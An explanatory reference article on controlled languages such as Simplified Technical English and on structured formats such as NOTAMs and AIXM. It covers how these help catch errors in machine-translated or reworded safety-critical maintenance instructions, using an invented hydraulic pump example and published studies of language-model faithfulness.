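# Controlled languages for checking machine-written safety-critical text

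## What are controlled languages, and what does checking a text mean?

A controlled natural language is a version of an ordinary language, usually English, with vocabulary and grammar restricted to reduce ambiguity. Aircraft manufacturers write maintenance manuals in one, and air traffic controllers speak another. Industry adopted these languages mainly so that people with little English could follow technical instructions. Language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, can now translate or reword a whole manual within hours, but somebody must then check the result. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, a study of farm machinery manuals, describes checking rather than translation as the bottleneck, because a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers who each know both the language and the machine. Controlled languages may make errors easier for software or a tired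 reviewer to find, though how much they help depends on the kind of error and the kind of check.

### One instruction, seven errors

Suppose a manufacturer has a source record, the approved data for removing and refitting the cover of a hydraulic pump. The pump, part number and values in this example are invented.

| Field | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Before loosening | Release hydraulic pressure, gauge at zero (mandatory) |
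| Bolts | 4, part number 2107 |
| Threads | No oil |
| Torque on refitting | 45 Nm |

A correct instruction could read:

> You must release the hydraulic pressure. When the gauge shows zero, loosen the 4 bolts of the pump cover. To refit the cover, use bolts with part number 2107. Do not put oil on the threads. Tighten the 4 bolts to 45 Nm.

A language model that rewords or translates these sentences could go wrong in at least seven ways.

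| Error | Wrong wording | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Tighten the 4 bolts to 450 Nm. | The bolts break. |
| Unit | Tighten the 4 bolts to 45 lb-ft. | The torque is about 61 Nm, a third too high. |
| Opposite word | You must apply the hydraulic pressure. | The mechanic works on a pressurized pump. |
| Weakened obligation | You should release the hydraulic pressure. | A mechanic in a hurry skips the step. |
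| Lost negation | Put oil on the threads. | At the same torque, oiled bolts stretch further. |
| Lost condition | Loosen the 4 bolts of the pump cover. | Nobody waits for the gauge, and oil sprays out. |
| Valid but wrong part | Use bolts with part number 2170. | The bolt exists, but it is too short. |

Oksanen planted errors of every type except the wrong part in real manuals in 24 languages. Wrong-part errors are added here for maintenance work, where a catalogue may list many similar part numbers. In the Finnish manual for a hay rake, for example, a service interval of 30 hours became 300, and an instruction to switch off the drive shaft became an instruction to switch it on. All seven faulty sentences are ordinary English, with no misspelling or awkward phrase to alert a reader.

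### Why fluent wording proves little

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, usually one of the most likely, appends it and repeats the process. Training has fitted these probabilities to a very large body of text. The procedure does not check the finished sentence against reference data, such as a table of torques.

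Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this produces clean spelling and unreliable facts. A model learns spelling because its patterns recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not memorized it can only guess. They prove that a model's error rate when generating text is, roughly, at least twice what its error rate would be when telling valid statements from invalid ones. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The torque for one cover on one pump is a similar kind of fact.

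The danger is smaller when the model's input includes the source record, because the model can copy from it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, which wrote sentences in four languages from small sets of facts in a fixed format. Another model scored each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts and, separately, for fluency. For the two largest models, no category of error affected more than 1.3% of outputs. The three smallest left out facts in 7% to 10% of outputs.

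Gemma 4 31B and the much smaller Tiny Aya had almost the same fluency scores, 3.76 and 3.74, but very different faithfulness scores, 4.94 and 3.66. The fluency scores are less reliable, since the judging model agreed only moderately with human raters on them. Even so, anyone who judged by style alone would have had trouble telling which model was more faithful.

In that experiment, the researchers deliberately misdated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 in one record, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, instead of following the record. Such corrections cannot have been common, because false records lowered average faithfulness by only 0.05 points. But in technical data, a model that has seen the usual torque for a certain size of bolt could replace an unusual one in the same way.

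Human readers are not well placed to notice when a rewritten text departs from its original. Decades of psychology research have found that people often take ease of reading as a sign of truth, and *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies this finding to machine-written text. Showing readers the original beside the new version helps only sometimes. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people rated translations shown beside the source. They rated the more faithful version higher for simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for difficult literary prose. This is a reason for caution, but it may not predict how well people check maintenance instructions, because the participants gave overall ratings rather than looking for errors, and a maintenance step is closer to a simple story than to difficult literary prose.

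### Four questions about a text

To ask whether an instruction is correct is really to ask four things, and they need different tools.

A conformance check tests whether a text obeys the rules of its language or format. Software can often do this deterministically, applying fixed rules that always give the same answer for the same text. In the pump example, the check detects the weakened obligation if the rules forbid "should", and the unit error if they list the permitted units. It would also detect the lost condition if the format had a compulsory field for preconditions. The oiled threads and part 2170 pass, and so does 450 Nm unless the rules set a range for torques.

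One way to check a text is to look for contradictions within it. An order to apply pressure conflicts with an order to wait until the gauge shows zero, so a checker with some knowledge of what gauges measure can detect that "apply" was written in place of its opposite. This check would also catch a wrong count of bolts, because the count appears twice in the instruction. It would miss a wrong torque, because the torque appears only once.

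A faithfulness check, which compares a text with its source record, can expose all seven errors if the record holds the relevant detail and the checker recognizes it in other words. Errors in numbers, units and part numbers are easy to catch. Missing clauses are harder because nothing on the page looks wrong. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) describes models that turned food-safety regulations into a structured language for software tests, and treats dropped clauses as the most consequential failure. Reviewers expect models to invent things, so they spot invented content more easily. Omissions are also frequent. *DoGBench* (2026) found missing prerequisites, which are the same error as a lost condition, in 21.0% of 1,267 pieces of software documentation written by AI agents, and technical inaccuracies in 36.6%.

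Comparing a text with its source record cannot show whether the record is true of the machine. Someone who knows the pump might catch any of the seven errors, and could also catch a record that gives 45 Nm where the pump needs 54. Faulty sources are a problem in aviation. In *Classification and Analysis of Errors Reported in Aircraft Maintenance Manuals*, Rogers, Hamblin and Chaparro (2008) examined 467 change requests that four aircraft manufacturers had received about their own manuals. On average, 10.5% of the changes concerned incorrect information within a step, and about half asked for something to be added. They also mention a fatal accident to a Beechcraft 1900D in 2003, for which US investigators listed the manufacturer's erroneous drawing of a trim drum among the factors, along with an improperly replaced cable and a checklist that the crew did not follow. If a model had faithfully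 described that drawing, its text would have passed a faithfulness check despite repeating the error.

### Detection and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a checker works. The detection rate is the share of errors that it flags, which researchers measure by planting known errors in sound text and counting how many the checker finds. The false alarm rate is the share of sound texts that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, because one that flags every sentence has a perfect detection rate but is useless.

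Oksanen planted 5,332 errors, one to a passage, and trained a small language model to compare each translated passage with the English. It flagged 91% of the planted errors and 3.4% of a sample of unaltered passages. Those figures look good until one does the sum for a whole manual. If 20 of 10,000 passages contain an error, such a checker finds about 18 of them and also flags some 340 of the others, so only about one alert in twenty is real. (A published translation may of course contain errors of its own, but when Oksanen went through a sample of the Finnish alerts, most were false.)

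The same checker flagged 12.7% of edits that changed only the form of a passage, such as replacing a decimal point with a comma. A restricted language ought to reduce these false alarms, because if its rules permit only one way of writing 45 Nm, there are fewer harmless variants to flag.

### Languages for readers, languages for logic

In *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, Kuhn (2015) defines a controlled natural language as one that is based on a single natural language and is more restrictive than it, but close enough to it that its speakers can understand the controlled version intuitively. It must also be deliberately designed, which excludes trade jargon that develops on its own. The survey covers 100 controlled languages based on English.

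One family of controlled languages is meant for human readers. Its rules remove common causes of misunderstanding, for example by allowing each word a single meaning. Maintworld's *The Role of Simplified Technical English in Aviation Maintenance* quotes a manual that used "round" in several senses, beginning with the instruction "Round the edges of the round cap". Simplified Technical English (STE), the aerospace industry's controlled English, belongs to this family. Kuhn judges it considerably more precise than full English but not precise enough for a computer to interpret reliably.

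In the other family, formal controlled languages, fixed rules translate every permitted sentence into logic. "Every bolt is a fastener" becomes "for any x, if x is a bolt, then x is a fastener", and software can then compute what follows from it and what contradicts it. Attempto Controlled English, first presented in 1996 for software specifications, is one such language.

More precise controlled languages tend to be less expressive, meaning they can state a narrower range of things. Kuhn scored all the languages from 1 to 5 on both properties and found a correlation of −0.66. The scores are one researcher's classification, with best guesses where documentation was thin, but a negative correlation is what one would expect.

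The families overlap. Engineers at Ford write assembly instructions in a language called SLANG, with sentences such as "APPLY GREASE TO RUBBER O-RING AND CORE OPENING". Workers can read these instructions, and Ford's software can calculate labor times from them.

A structured format restricts writing differently. Like the source record for the pump, it has named fields with permitted types and values instead of sentences. Software can reject a torque value without a unit, or keep a form open until the precondition is filled in. Each value sits in a known place, so comparing it with the source is simple. But a writer has nowhere to put information that no field was designed to hold. STE would let the writer add a sentence, though a checker would then have to work out what it means.

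Controlled languages designed for human readers are the older family. In 1930 Charles Ogden published Basic English for communication between nations. It had 850 root words and only 18 verbs, so "insert" became "put in". The machinery maker Caterpillar built on it in 1971 with Caterpillar Fundamental English. The company had more than 20,000 publications for readers who spoke over 50 languages, and hoped that a course of 30 lessons would make translation unnecessary. It abandoned the language in 1982, partly because, Kuhn reports, it could not enforce the guidelines in its writers' documents. Rules such as "Avoid long and complicated sentences" give a checker few concrete criteria to apply. For the successor, Caterpillar Technical English, the company wanted restrictions that it could enforce.

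Adriaens and Schreurs, in *From COGRAM to ALCOGRAM* (1992), trace the language that European aerospace manufacturers developed for aircraft maintenance back to Caterpillar's, through a derivative called ILSAM. According to ASD, the industry association that owns the standard, airlines prompted the work, and 80% of them were from countries where English was not the main language. The manufacturers released their Simplified English in 1986. The current version, Issue 9 of STE (January 2025), has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words.

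## What do the aerospace writing rules require, and can a language model keep to them?

STE's rules limit how writers may form sentences, and its dictionary limits which words they may use. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 words that writers may not use, with suggested replacements. The standard changes slowly. *ASD-STE100 Issue 9* (Zambrini, 2025) reports that the latest issue has no new rules, although the maintainers reworded 31 of the existing 53 and updated 555 dictionary entries. The ASD Simplified Technical English Maintenance Group (STEMG), a working group of industry and language experts, maintains the standard and plans to publish Issue 10 in January 2028.

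### One word, one meaning

Where English has several words for the same thing, STE keeps one. STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of "start", which replaces "begin", "commence", "initiate" and "originate". Where one English word has several meanings, STE usually keeps one meaning. "Fall" means only to move down under gravity, so a writer must say that a pressure "decreases". "About" means "concerned with", so a writer must use "approximately" for a rough quantity. Most words also have a single part of speech. "Check" is a noun, so "check the lights" becomes "do a check of the lights". TechScribe, a documentation company that makes an STE checker, gives another example in *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English*. "Follow" means only "come after", so a writer must tell mechanics to "obey" safety instructions.

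The 900 words in STE's shared dictionary are too few to describe an aircraft, so each company may add its own technical nouns and technical verbs. A term has to fit one of the categories in the standard, and STEMG accepts terms from engineering drawings, official documents and company glossaries. It may contain an unapproved word. For example, "main" is unapproved, but a company whose drawings label a part "main landing gear" may keep that name.

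Many of the sentence rules set numerical limits. A sentence may have at most 20 words in a procedure and 25 in a description, and a paragraph may have at most six sentences. A noun made of several words may have at most three, so the writer has to break up "forward turbine overheat thermocouple terminal tags". Each sentence of a procedure contains one instruction, unless the reader must do two things at the same time. Instructions take the command form, as in "Install the component". STEMG objects to "The component must be installed" because it does not address the reader directly and so could be ambiguous. A condition that the reader needs to know before acting goes at the start of the sentence.

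The standard requires writers of safety instructions to label the level of risk, start with a command or a condition, and then explain what could happen. "Warning" signals danger to people and "caution" danger to equipment. *Expert in the Loop* (Nieminen, 2025), a master's thesis on technical writing at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, reproduces one of the standard's examples. The faulty text is a caution that says extreme cleanliness of oxygen tubes is imperative. The corrected text is a warning, and it adds that oxygen and grease make an explosive mixture that can injure or kill. Companies do not always apply these rules in full. According to STEMG, some leave the content of safety instructions to their legal departments because of liability, and how much STE the instructions use then depends on company policy.

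### A place for every step

STE sets rules for sentences and paragraphs but few for the layout of a manual. S1000D, a standard for producing technical publications, covers layout. In S1000D, writers put their text between XML tags, machine-readable labels that mark what each piece of text is. ASD notes that S1000D recommends STE, while the ATA specification for commercial aviation has required it since 1986.

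Saab's manuals for the Gripen fighter follow S1000D. The ones Nieminen studied cover removing and installing parts, and they mostly have the same five headings in the same order: prepare the aircraft, remove, install, do a check, and restore the aircraft. In a manual like that, releasing hydraulic pressure from the pump would go under the first heading and the 45 Nm torque under the third. Nothing in the invented source record would go under the fourth. A reviewer who saw the empty heading might ask whether the record should include a leak test, and would be less likely to ask when reading continuous prose.

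Fixed headings also helped Saab's researchers compare texts with their sources. In an earlier thesis, Bengtsson and Habbe tried to match short passages in the engineers' source documents with passages in the finished manuals. Source documents averaged 54 passages and manuals 65, and automatic matching by similarity of meaning gave very poor results. Nieminen matched whole sections under the five headings instead. This worked, but it took a good deal of correction by hand because the engineers write without strict guidelines and had sometimes left out headings or merged two into one.

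### Rewriting the pump instruction

A hurried engineer might put the whole job into one sentence:

> The 4 pump cover retaining bolts should be loosened once the hydraulic pressure has been released and gauge shows zero; when refitting the cover, fit bolts with part number 2107, don't oil the threads and tighten the 4 fasteners to 45 Nm.

Most mechanics would understand this, and every value in it agrees with the source record. In STE it could read:

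> Release the hydraulic pressure. When the gauge shows zero, loosen the 4 bolts of the pump cover. To install the cover, use bolts with part number 2107. Do not put oil on the threads. Tighten the 4 bolts to 45 Nm.

| Original | STE version | Rule behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence of more than 40 words | Five sentences, the longest with 13 words | 5.1, sentence length |
| Four actions in one sentence | One action in each sentence | 5.2, one instruction |
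| "should be loosened" | "loosen" | 5.3, command form; 3.6, active voice; 1.1, approved words |
| "has been released" | "Release" | 3.2, permitted verb forms |
| Condition after the action | "When the gauge shows zero," | 5.4, comma after an opening condition |
| "gauge" | "the gauge" | 4.5, articles |
| "pump cover retaining bolts" | "bolts of the pump cover" | 2.1, at most three words in a noun |
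| Semicolon | New sentence | 8.1, punctuation |
| "refitting" | "install" | 3.5, no "-ing" verbs; 1.1, approved words |
| "don't" | "Do not" | 4.2, contractions |
| "oil the threads" | "put oil on the threads" | 1.2 or 1.7, "oil" is a noun |
| "fasteners" | "bolts" | 1.11, one name for one thing |

Most of these changes help a checker as well as a reader. Once the bolts have only one name, software can find every sentence about them. The last change removes an ambiguity, since a mechanic could think "the 4 fasteners" were different parts from the bolts.

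The command form has a cost, though. The correct instruction at the start of this reference began "You must release the hydraulic pressure", and that sentence breaks rule 5.3. Without "must", the step that the source record marks as mandatory looks like all the others. STE handles the difference with a safety instruction:

> WARNING: RELEASE THE HYDRAULIC PRESSURE BEFORE YOU LOOSEN THE BOLTS. IF PRESSURIZED OIL TOUCHES YOUR SKIN, INJURIES CAN OCCUR.

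Rule 7.3, which is meant to make manuals safer, requires the explanation in the second sentence, but the source record does not contain one. A human writer would ask an engineer for it, but a language model might invent a plausible one to satisfy the rule. The reviewer would then have a statement about the hazard that no approved data supports.

### What a rule checker can settle

Software that checks text against STE is much older than language models. The checker that Boeing offers to other companies dates from 1990, and TechScribe lists more than a dozen such checkers. They have the same limits, because some rules can be checked by counting or looking words up, some depend on the grammar of the sentence, and others depend on what the writer meant.

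| A program can decide | A program must estimate | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Length of sentences and paragraphs | Part of speech | Whether a word has its approved meaning |
| Words on the unapproved list | Passive voice | Whether a paragraph has one topic |
| Semicolons and contractions | Missing articles | Whether a hazard calls for a warning or a caution |

The limit on sentence length depends on the kind of text, so a sentence of 23 words is acceptable in a description but too long in a procedure. TechScribe's checker cannot distinguish the two. *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9* explains that the checker flags every passive for the same reason, although a description may use the passive if nobody knows who or what did the action. Tags in a structured format could solve this if they marked each passage as a description or a procedure. ASD's *Tools for STE* warns that a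 checker without the company's glossary will report ordinary part names as unknown words, and stray line breaks in the middle of sentences can also produce false messages.

Grammar is harder to check. To enforce the rule on "oil", a program must work out that the word is a verb in "oil the threads" and a noun in "put oil on the threads". Boeing's checker does this by parsing each sentence, or computing its grammatical structure, with more than 400 rules of English syntax. TechScribe's rules for parts of speech deal mainly with nouns and verbs, so its checker gives no warning when a writer uses the approved adjective "general" as a noun for an army officer. Some sentences are ambiguous even to a linguist. "The bolts are tightened" may be a passive sentence that reports an action, or it may describe the state of the bolts, with "tightened" as an adjective, which STE permits. A checker has to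 choose one reading and will sometimes be wrong. It may also flag a missing article where English does not use one. ASD calls such messages "noise" and advises companies to ask how often a checker produces them before they buy it.

These programs most often fail on errors of meaning. One example in the standard is "Remove your gear from the work area", where "gear" is slang for belongings. TechScribe's checker accepts the sentence because "gear" is also a proper technical noun. A worse case came from machine translation at Saab, where Nieminen found that a program had translated *lucka*, the company's Swedish word for an access panel, as "doors", "covers", "gaps", "lids" and "holes" in different places. That breaks the rule that one thing has one name. But a manual can correctly mention a hole, so a program will detect the error only if someone has specified that "hole" is a wrong name for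 a panel.

TechScribe's checker usually catches an instruction that is not written as a command, because some other rule forbids the verb form. However, it misses instructions such as "You must open the door", so it would have passed the pump instruction "You must release the hydraulic pressure".

Boeing tells customers that no language checker, including its own, can guarantee full compliance with STE, because the goal of STE is clarity and "only human writers can judge" whether a sentence or paragraph makes good sense. Its checker reports unapproved words and constructions and offers approved alternatives, but it does not correct sentences. Boeing says that the checker detects wrong word meanings only "in limited fashion" and that some requirements depend on human understanding that computers cannot duplicate. ASD takes a similar view and recommends STE training for everyone who uses a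 checker, since an untrained writer cannot recognize a mistaken alert. It prefers that an editor run the program where writers have little feeling for language.

### Can a language model write it?

Boeing's argument concerns a parser, but a language model can at least attempt the rules about meaning, because it interprets each word in the context of the whole sentence. In the main public test of this, *SpeciaLex*, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) gave 15 models tasks drawn partly from the dictionary in Issue 7 of STE, with advice from two representatives of STEMG. Some items tested whether a word was used as its approved part of speech, and others whether it was used with its approved meaning. In one item, the sentence "Install additional light to improve visibility in the work area" misuses "light", because STE approves the word as an adjective for things of small weight. Every prompt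 included five worked examples.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall on the STE items. A score of 1 means every answer was right. BLOOM-7B, a much weaker open model, is included for comparison.

| Task | What the model had to do | GPT-4o | BLOOM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking (2 tests) | Answer yes or no: does the sentence obey the dictionary entry? | 0.89, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Identification (2 tests) | Name the word that breaks the entry | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.44, 0.59 |
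| Rewriting (3 tests) | Correct a sentence that breaks the entry | 0.75, 0.62, 0.48 | 0.66, 0.67, 0.69 |
| Open generation (3 tests) | Write a new sentence that obeys the entry | 0.92, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.25 |

GPT-4o was good at judging sentences and at writing new ones. Eight other models also wrote new sentences well, scoring at least 0.73 on all three tests. GPT-4o stood out most on the first checking test, where 13 of the 15 models scored between 0.38 and 0.56, about what guessing gives on a yes-or-no question.

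The weak scores for rewriting matter most because technical writers would mainly want a model for rewriting. They usually start from an engineer's text and must keep its content, whereas a model writing a new sentence can choose content that makes the rule easy to follow.

Still, there is some reason to doubt the rewriting scores. BLOOM-7B beat GPT-4o on two of the three rewriting tests, but it is unlikely to be the better writer. The scoring may explain the result. A program that labels parts of speech checked whether the target word had the right one, and GPT-4 judged whether the word had its approved meaning. Either could be wrong, and neither checked whether the new sentence kept the content of the old one. A model could therefore score a point for a sentence that used "light" correctly but left out half the instruction.

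*SpeciaLex* also covers only part of STE. The experts from STEMG recommended leaving out rules on phrasing, such as one topic per paragraph, and a program can already check sentence length. The benchmark therefore measures the use of single words, the part of the standard where a language model can add the most to a conventional checker.

The newer evidence is limited. *Standardizing Intelligence* (Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) graded 15 models on a four-level scale for how well they follow standards of any kind. Only OpenAI's o1 and o3 reached the third level, which requires a model to match domain experts and justify its decisions, and no model reached the fourth. The grades came from published accounts of the models, not a new test, and the evidence for o1 and o3 concerned OpenAI's own safety policies, so the grades are weak evidence of how well models handle technical English.

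At Saab in 2025, Nieminen tested a small language model, Mistral-7B, on STE. She trained it further on real pairs of engineers' documents and finished manuals, and on examples that technical writers had prepared. Six technical writers then ranked three answers to each prompt, without knowing which came from the trained model, the original model or a human writer. In 66 rankings, the trained model came first 30 times, the human text 25 times and the original model 11 times. In the 18 rankings where the writers concentrated on STE, the original model came first only once. It kept using words such as "perform", "initiate" and "terminate" where STE has "do", "start" and "stop".

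The writers' comments are more useful than the rankings. They praised the trained model's short, direct sentences and approved verbs, but noted that one output had lost a section on recommended torque values, another had left out a safety step from the start of the source text, and a third had "lost some meaning", though its STE was good. The original model also made content errors, such as adding parts to install that the prompt had not mentioned. There are too few examples to tell which model was more faithful, but the comments show that a text can satisfy an experienced STE writer on style while omitting an essential step.

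In the earlier Saab thesis, an automatic checker similarly missed faults in a model's output. Nieminen reports that Bengtsson and Habbe trained two versions of the same Mistral model by different methods and scored them with Acrolinx, a commercial checker that Saab's writers use. One version scored higher on STE, consistency and terminology, and its output was also closer to the finished manuals on other automatic measures. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that this version often invented content and repeated itself, so they preferred the other one.

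Nobody seems to have published a test of the strongest 2026 models on STE. Models have improved so much since GPT-4o that its scores are out of date, and a current model with the standard in its prompt would very probably do better on single words. How much better is unmeasured, as is whether it would keep the content intact while rewording a manual. Research in a neighbouring field has got further. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) tests how well models review draft Chinese standards against GB/T 1.1, the national rules for writing such documents. Its catalogue of errors includes undefined terms, several names for one concept, and body text that does not cover what the scope section promises. Some components of its review system combine prompts with deterministic rules, while others are language models that specialize in one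 aspect of the document or one type of error. The same division would suit STE, since a program can count words more reliably and with less computation than a model can, and a model has a better chance with words like "gear".

### Where the maintenance group stands

STEMG set out its position in *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026. The group accepts that companies already use language models widely to draft and translate technical content. It counts automated compliance checks among the benefits, "but currently with varying levels of accuracy". The risks it lists include undetected inaccuracies, weaker control of terminology, and difficulty tracing where a statement came from. It recommends developing benchmarks for AI performance in STE writing and translation, which suggests that it considers the existing ones inadequate. In the meantime,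 it says, AI "should assist, not replace, human authors". It also says that companies should disclose AI-assisted content and that the human author or organization remains responsible for it. The group endorses no tools, AI-based or otherwise. The paper is guidance from people who know the standard well, but it contains no measurements of how accurate the tools are.

ASD still tells users that no checking tool can convert ordinary text into STE, which is now only partly true. It holds for checkers that flag words and leave the rewriting to a person. The Saab experiments show that language models do convert text, but the models may change its content.

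The claim that STE preserves meaning also depends on the writer. STEMG says that correct use of STE does not alter the meaning of a technical text, because the standard requires a writer with a high level of technical and linguistic expertise. On this view, a good STE writer knows the machine, has advanced English and knows the rules. A language model can produce the same sentences without having examined the pump or read its drawings, so readers cannot infer from the style that somebody with that knowledge wrote or checked the text.

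### A conforming instruction with the wrong torque

Suppose a model rewords the pump instruction and produces this:

> Apply the hydraulic pressure. Loosen the 4 bolts of the pump cover. To install the cover, use bolts with part number 2170. Put oil on the threads. Tighten the 4 bolts to 450 Nm.

A strict checker would find nothing to report in the text, but a mechanic who followed it would pressurize the pump, open it without waiting for the gauge, fit the wrong bolts, oil them and tighten them to ten times the correct torque. The longest sentence has ten words. Every instruction is a command in the active voice, and no sentence has more than one. "Apply", "loosen", "install", "use", "put" and "tighten" are all approved verbs, and "bolt", "thread" and "pump cover" are the sort of technical nouns that any company would list. No articles are missing, and the bolts have the same name throughout.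 An expert in STE who had not seen the source record might well approve the text.

STE is certain to rule out only one of the seven errors described earlier, the weakened obligation, because "should" is not an approved word. Software can block unapproved words while a model generates text, but this would not stop the model from writing 450 instead of 45, because STE allows both numbers.

STE can also make an omission harder to see. Each step is a complete short sentence, so a model can drop one without breaking the grammar. The instruction above omits the wait for the gauge, and nothing in its grammar shows this. In the engineer's long sentence, the condition was attached to the verb "loosened", so a careless deletion might have left a fragment.

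The same regularity also helps anyone who has the source record. If every torque step in a manual has the form "Tighten the 4 bolts to 45 Nm", a short program can extract the number of bolts, the value and the unit and compare them with the record. It could also check part numbers and compare the number of steps with the number of entries in the record. With the engineer's version, the program would first have to work out that the fasteners were the bolts. STE does not guarantee a uniform pattern, because it also permits "Torque the bolts to 45 Nm". Only a further rule on consistent wording tells the writer to choose one form and keep to it, and TechScribe's checker cannot enforce that rule.

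## What do notices to pilots show about structured formats?

A structured format can restrict the numbers and names that STE leaves unrestricted. Aviation has long used one for NOTAMs, which are official notices to pilots about temporary hazards or changes, such as a closed runway. Part of a NOTAM is code in fixed fields, and part is abbreviated English. A program can easily check the coded fields but can hardly check the English.

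### A runway closure, field by field

The airport, codes and times in this notice are invented.

```
A0412/26 NOTAMN
Q) XAAA/QMRLC/IV/NBO/A/000/999/5012N01034E005
A) XABC  B) 2612100600  C) 2612101800
E) RWY 09/27 CLSD DUE TO WIP. EQPT 40M N OF RWY TIL 2000.
```

The notice means that runway 09/27 at airport XABC is closed from 06:00 to 18:00 on 10 December 2026 because of work in progress, and that equipment will stand 40 metres north of the runway until 20:00. The runway has two numbers because aircraft can use it from either end. The notice follows the layout of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2016-02* (2016), a proposal by the European aviation regulator, gives instructions for each field.

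| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A0412/26 NOTAMN | Notice 412 of 2026 in series A; N for new, where R would replace an earlier notice and C would cancel one |
| XAAA | The flight information region, the block of airspace around the airport |
| QMRLC | Q begins every code; MR is the subject, a runway; LC is the condition, closed |
| IV | Concerns flights under instrument rules and under visual rules |
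| NBO | For the immediate attention of crews, for preflight bulletins, and about flight operations |
| A | Concerns an aerodrome |
| 000/999 | Lower and upper height limits, here the default values |
| 5012N01034E005 | The centre of the affected area, to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, and its radius in nautical miles |
| A) | The airport |
| B) and C) | Start and end: year, month, day, hour and minute in UTC, the world's reference time |
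| E) | Free text, with standard abbreviations |

A notice that closes a runway gives the subject and the condition twice, as QMRLC in the code and as RWY and CLSD in the text. A program can compare the two and catch a notice coded as a closed runway whose text describes a closed taxiway. For cancellations, EASA's instructions require the text to repeat the subject and its status so that plausibility checks are possible. But the coded line doesn't include the runway's number, so this comparison can't catch a wrong number in the text.

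The format also allows the writer to enter XX when no code fits the subject or the condition, and to explain the matter in plain language. A notice coded QXXXX conforms to the format, but its code gives no information about what has happened.

### The same closure as data

A digital NOTAM stores the same information in a set of database records. The usual format is the Aeronautical Information Exchange Model (AIXM), which describes airports, runways, taxiways and airspace as objects with named properties. Each object has a baseline record of its normal state, and a temporary change is a second record that overrides baseline values for a fixed period. In one example from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, a taxiway's status changes from NORMAL to CLOSED on 10 September 2020, and the normal value applies again after 14 October.

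The invented runway closure needs one record for the event and one for each landing direction. In simplified form:

| Record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Type | RWY.CLS, a runway closure |
| Event | Start and end | 10 December 2026, 06:00 and 18:00 UTC |
| Temporary change to direction 09 | Operational status | CLOSED |
| Temporary change to direction 27 | Operational status | CLOSED |
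| Both temporary changes | Reason, as free text | Work in progress |
| Both temporary changes | Note, as free text | Equipment 40 m north of the runway until 20:00 |

AIXM has fields for much of the information that an ordinary NOTAM gives only as text. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Appendix A. Examples* includes the notice "RWY 06/24 CLSD EXC 1HR PPR", followed by a radio frequency and a telephone number. The runway is closed except to pilots who get permission an hour ahead. Under EUROCONTROL's encoding rules, the exception becomes a permitted use with the type CONDITIONAL, a permission time of 1 and the unit "hour". A program can check these fields for a missing unit, which it could not reliably do with the abbreviated text.

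According to EUROCONTROL's *AIXM Business Rules*, the data schema enforces lists of permitted values, ranges and patterns. It does not enforce relations between fields or require the fields that a particular group of users needs. Separate rules do that, and since 2024 EUROCONTROL has written them in a controlled language with a strict grammar so that software can generate test programs from them. One sample rule, which begins "It is prohibited that Runway has", forbids two records of the same runway from giving it different types.

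The event type matters too, because it determines which checks apply. EUROCONTROL's *Event extension* gives this as one reason for recording it. The table below applies such checks to possible mistakes in the invented closure, assuming that XABC has two runways, 09/27 and 18/36.

| Mistake | Can a program find it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The status is "CLOSD" | Yes | The value is not on the permitted list |
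| The runway is 10/28 | Yes | XABC has no baseline record for it |
| The closure ends on 9 December | Yes | The end comes before the start |
| A schedule within the closure begins at 08:00 | Yes | The first period of a schedule must start when the event starts |
| Only direction 09 is closed | Sometimes | The format also allows the closure of a single direction |
| The runway is 18/36 | No | The runway exists |
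| The closure ends on 11 December | No | The date is possible |
| The note gives 22:00 for the equipment | No | The time is in free text |

The mistakes that a structured format misses resemble the valid but wrong part number in the pump instruction. Finding them would require comparing the notice with what the airport decided.

The note about equipment creates another problem, even when every value in it is right. The notice expires when the closure ends at 18:00, so briefing software would leave it out for a flight that lands at 19:00, although the equipment will still be there. EUROCONTROL's runway-closure rules exclude a runway that is open but calls for caution, and assign that case to another type of event. The author should have issued a second notice, but a program would have to interpret the note to detect that one was missing.

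Fixed fields can introduce errors of their own. A temporary record in AIXM replaces all the baseline information about a runway's availability for as long as it lasts. If an airport closes a runway every night for a week, a record of only the closures would omit the runway's daytime availability, so the software has to copy the normal daytime availability into the record. EUROCONTROL recommends showing operators a calendar for each runway direction, with the copied periods in a different colour, which lets a person check the result quickly.

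Rounding is another source of error. The coded line gives the centre of the affected area to the nearest minute. One minute of latitude is about one nautical mile, and so is one minute of longitude at the equator, so rounding can move the centre by up to half a mile north or south and half a mile east or west, or about 0.71 miles in total (√(0.5² + 0.5²)). A circle drawn tightly around a small parachuting area could then miss part of it. EUROCONTROL's *Item Q* therefore suggests adding 0.71 to the calculated radius and rounding up, so an area with a radius of 1 mile gets a circle with a radius of 2 miles.

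### What the FAA changed and what it kept

The United States has just replaced the 1985 computer system behind its notices to pilots (NOTAMs). In January 2023, a corrupted database file brought the old system down, and the FAA ordered the first nationwide ground stop since 2001, according to AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul*.

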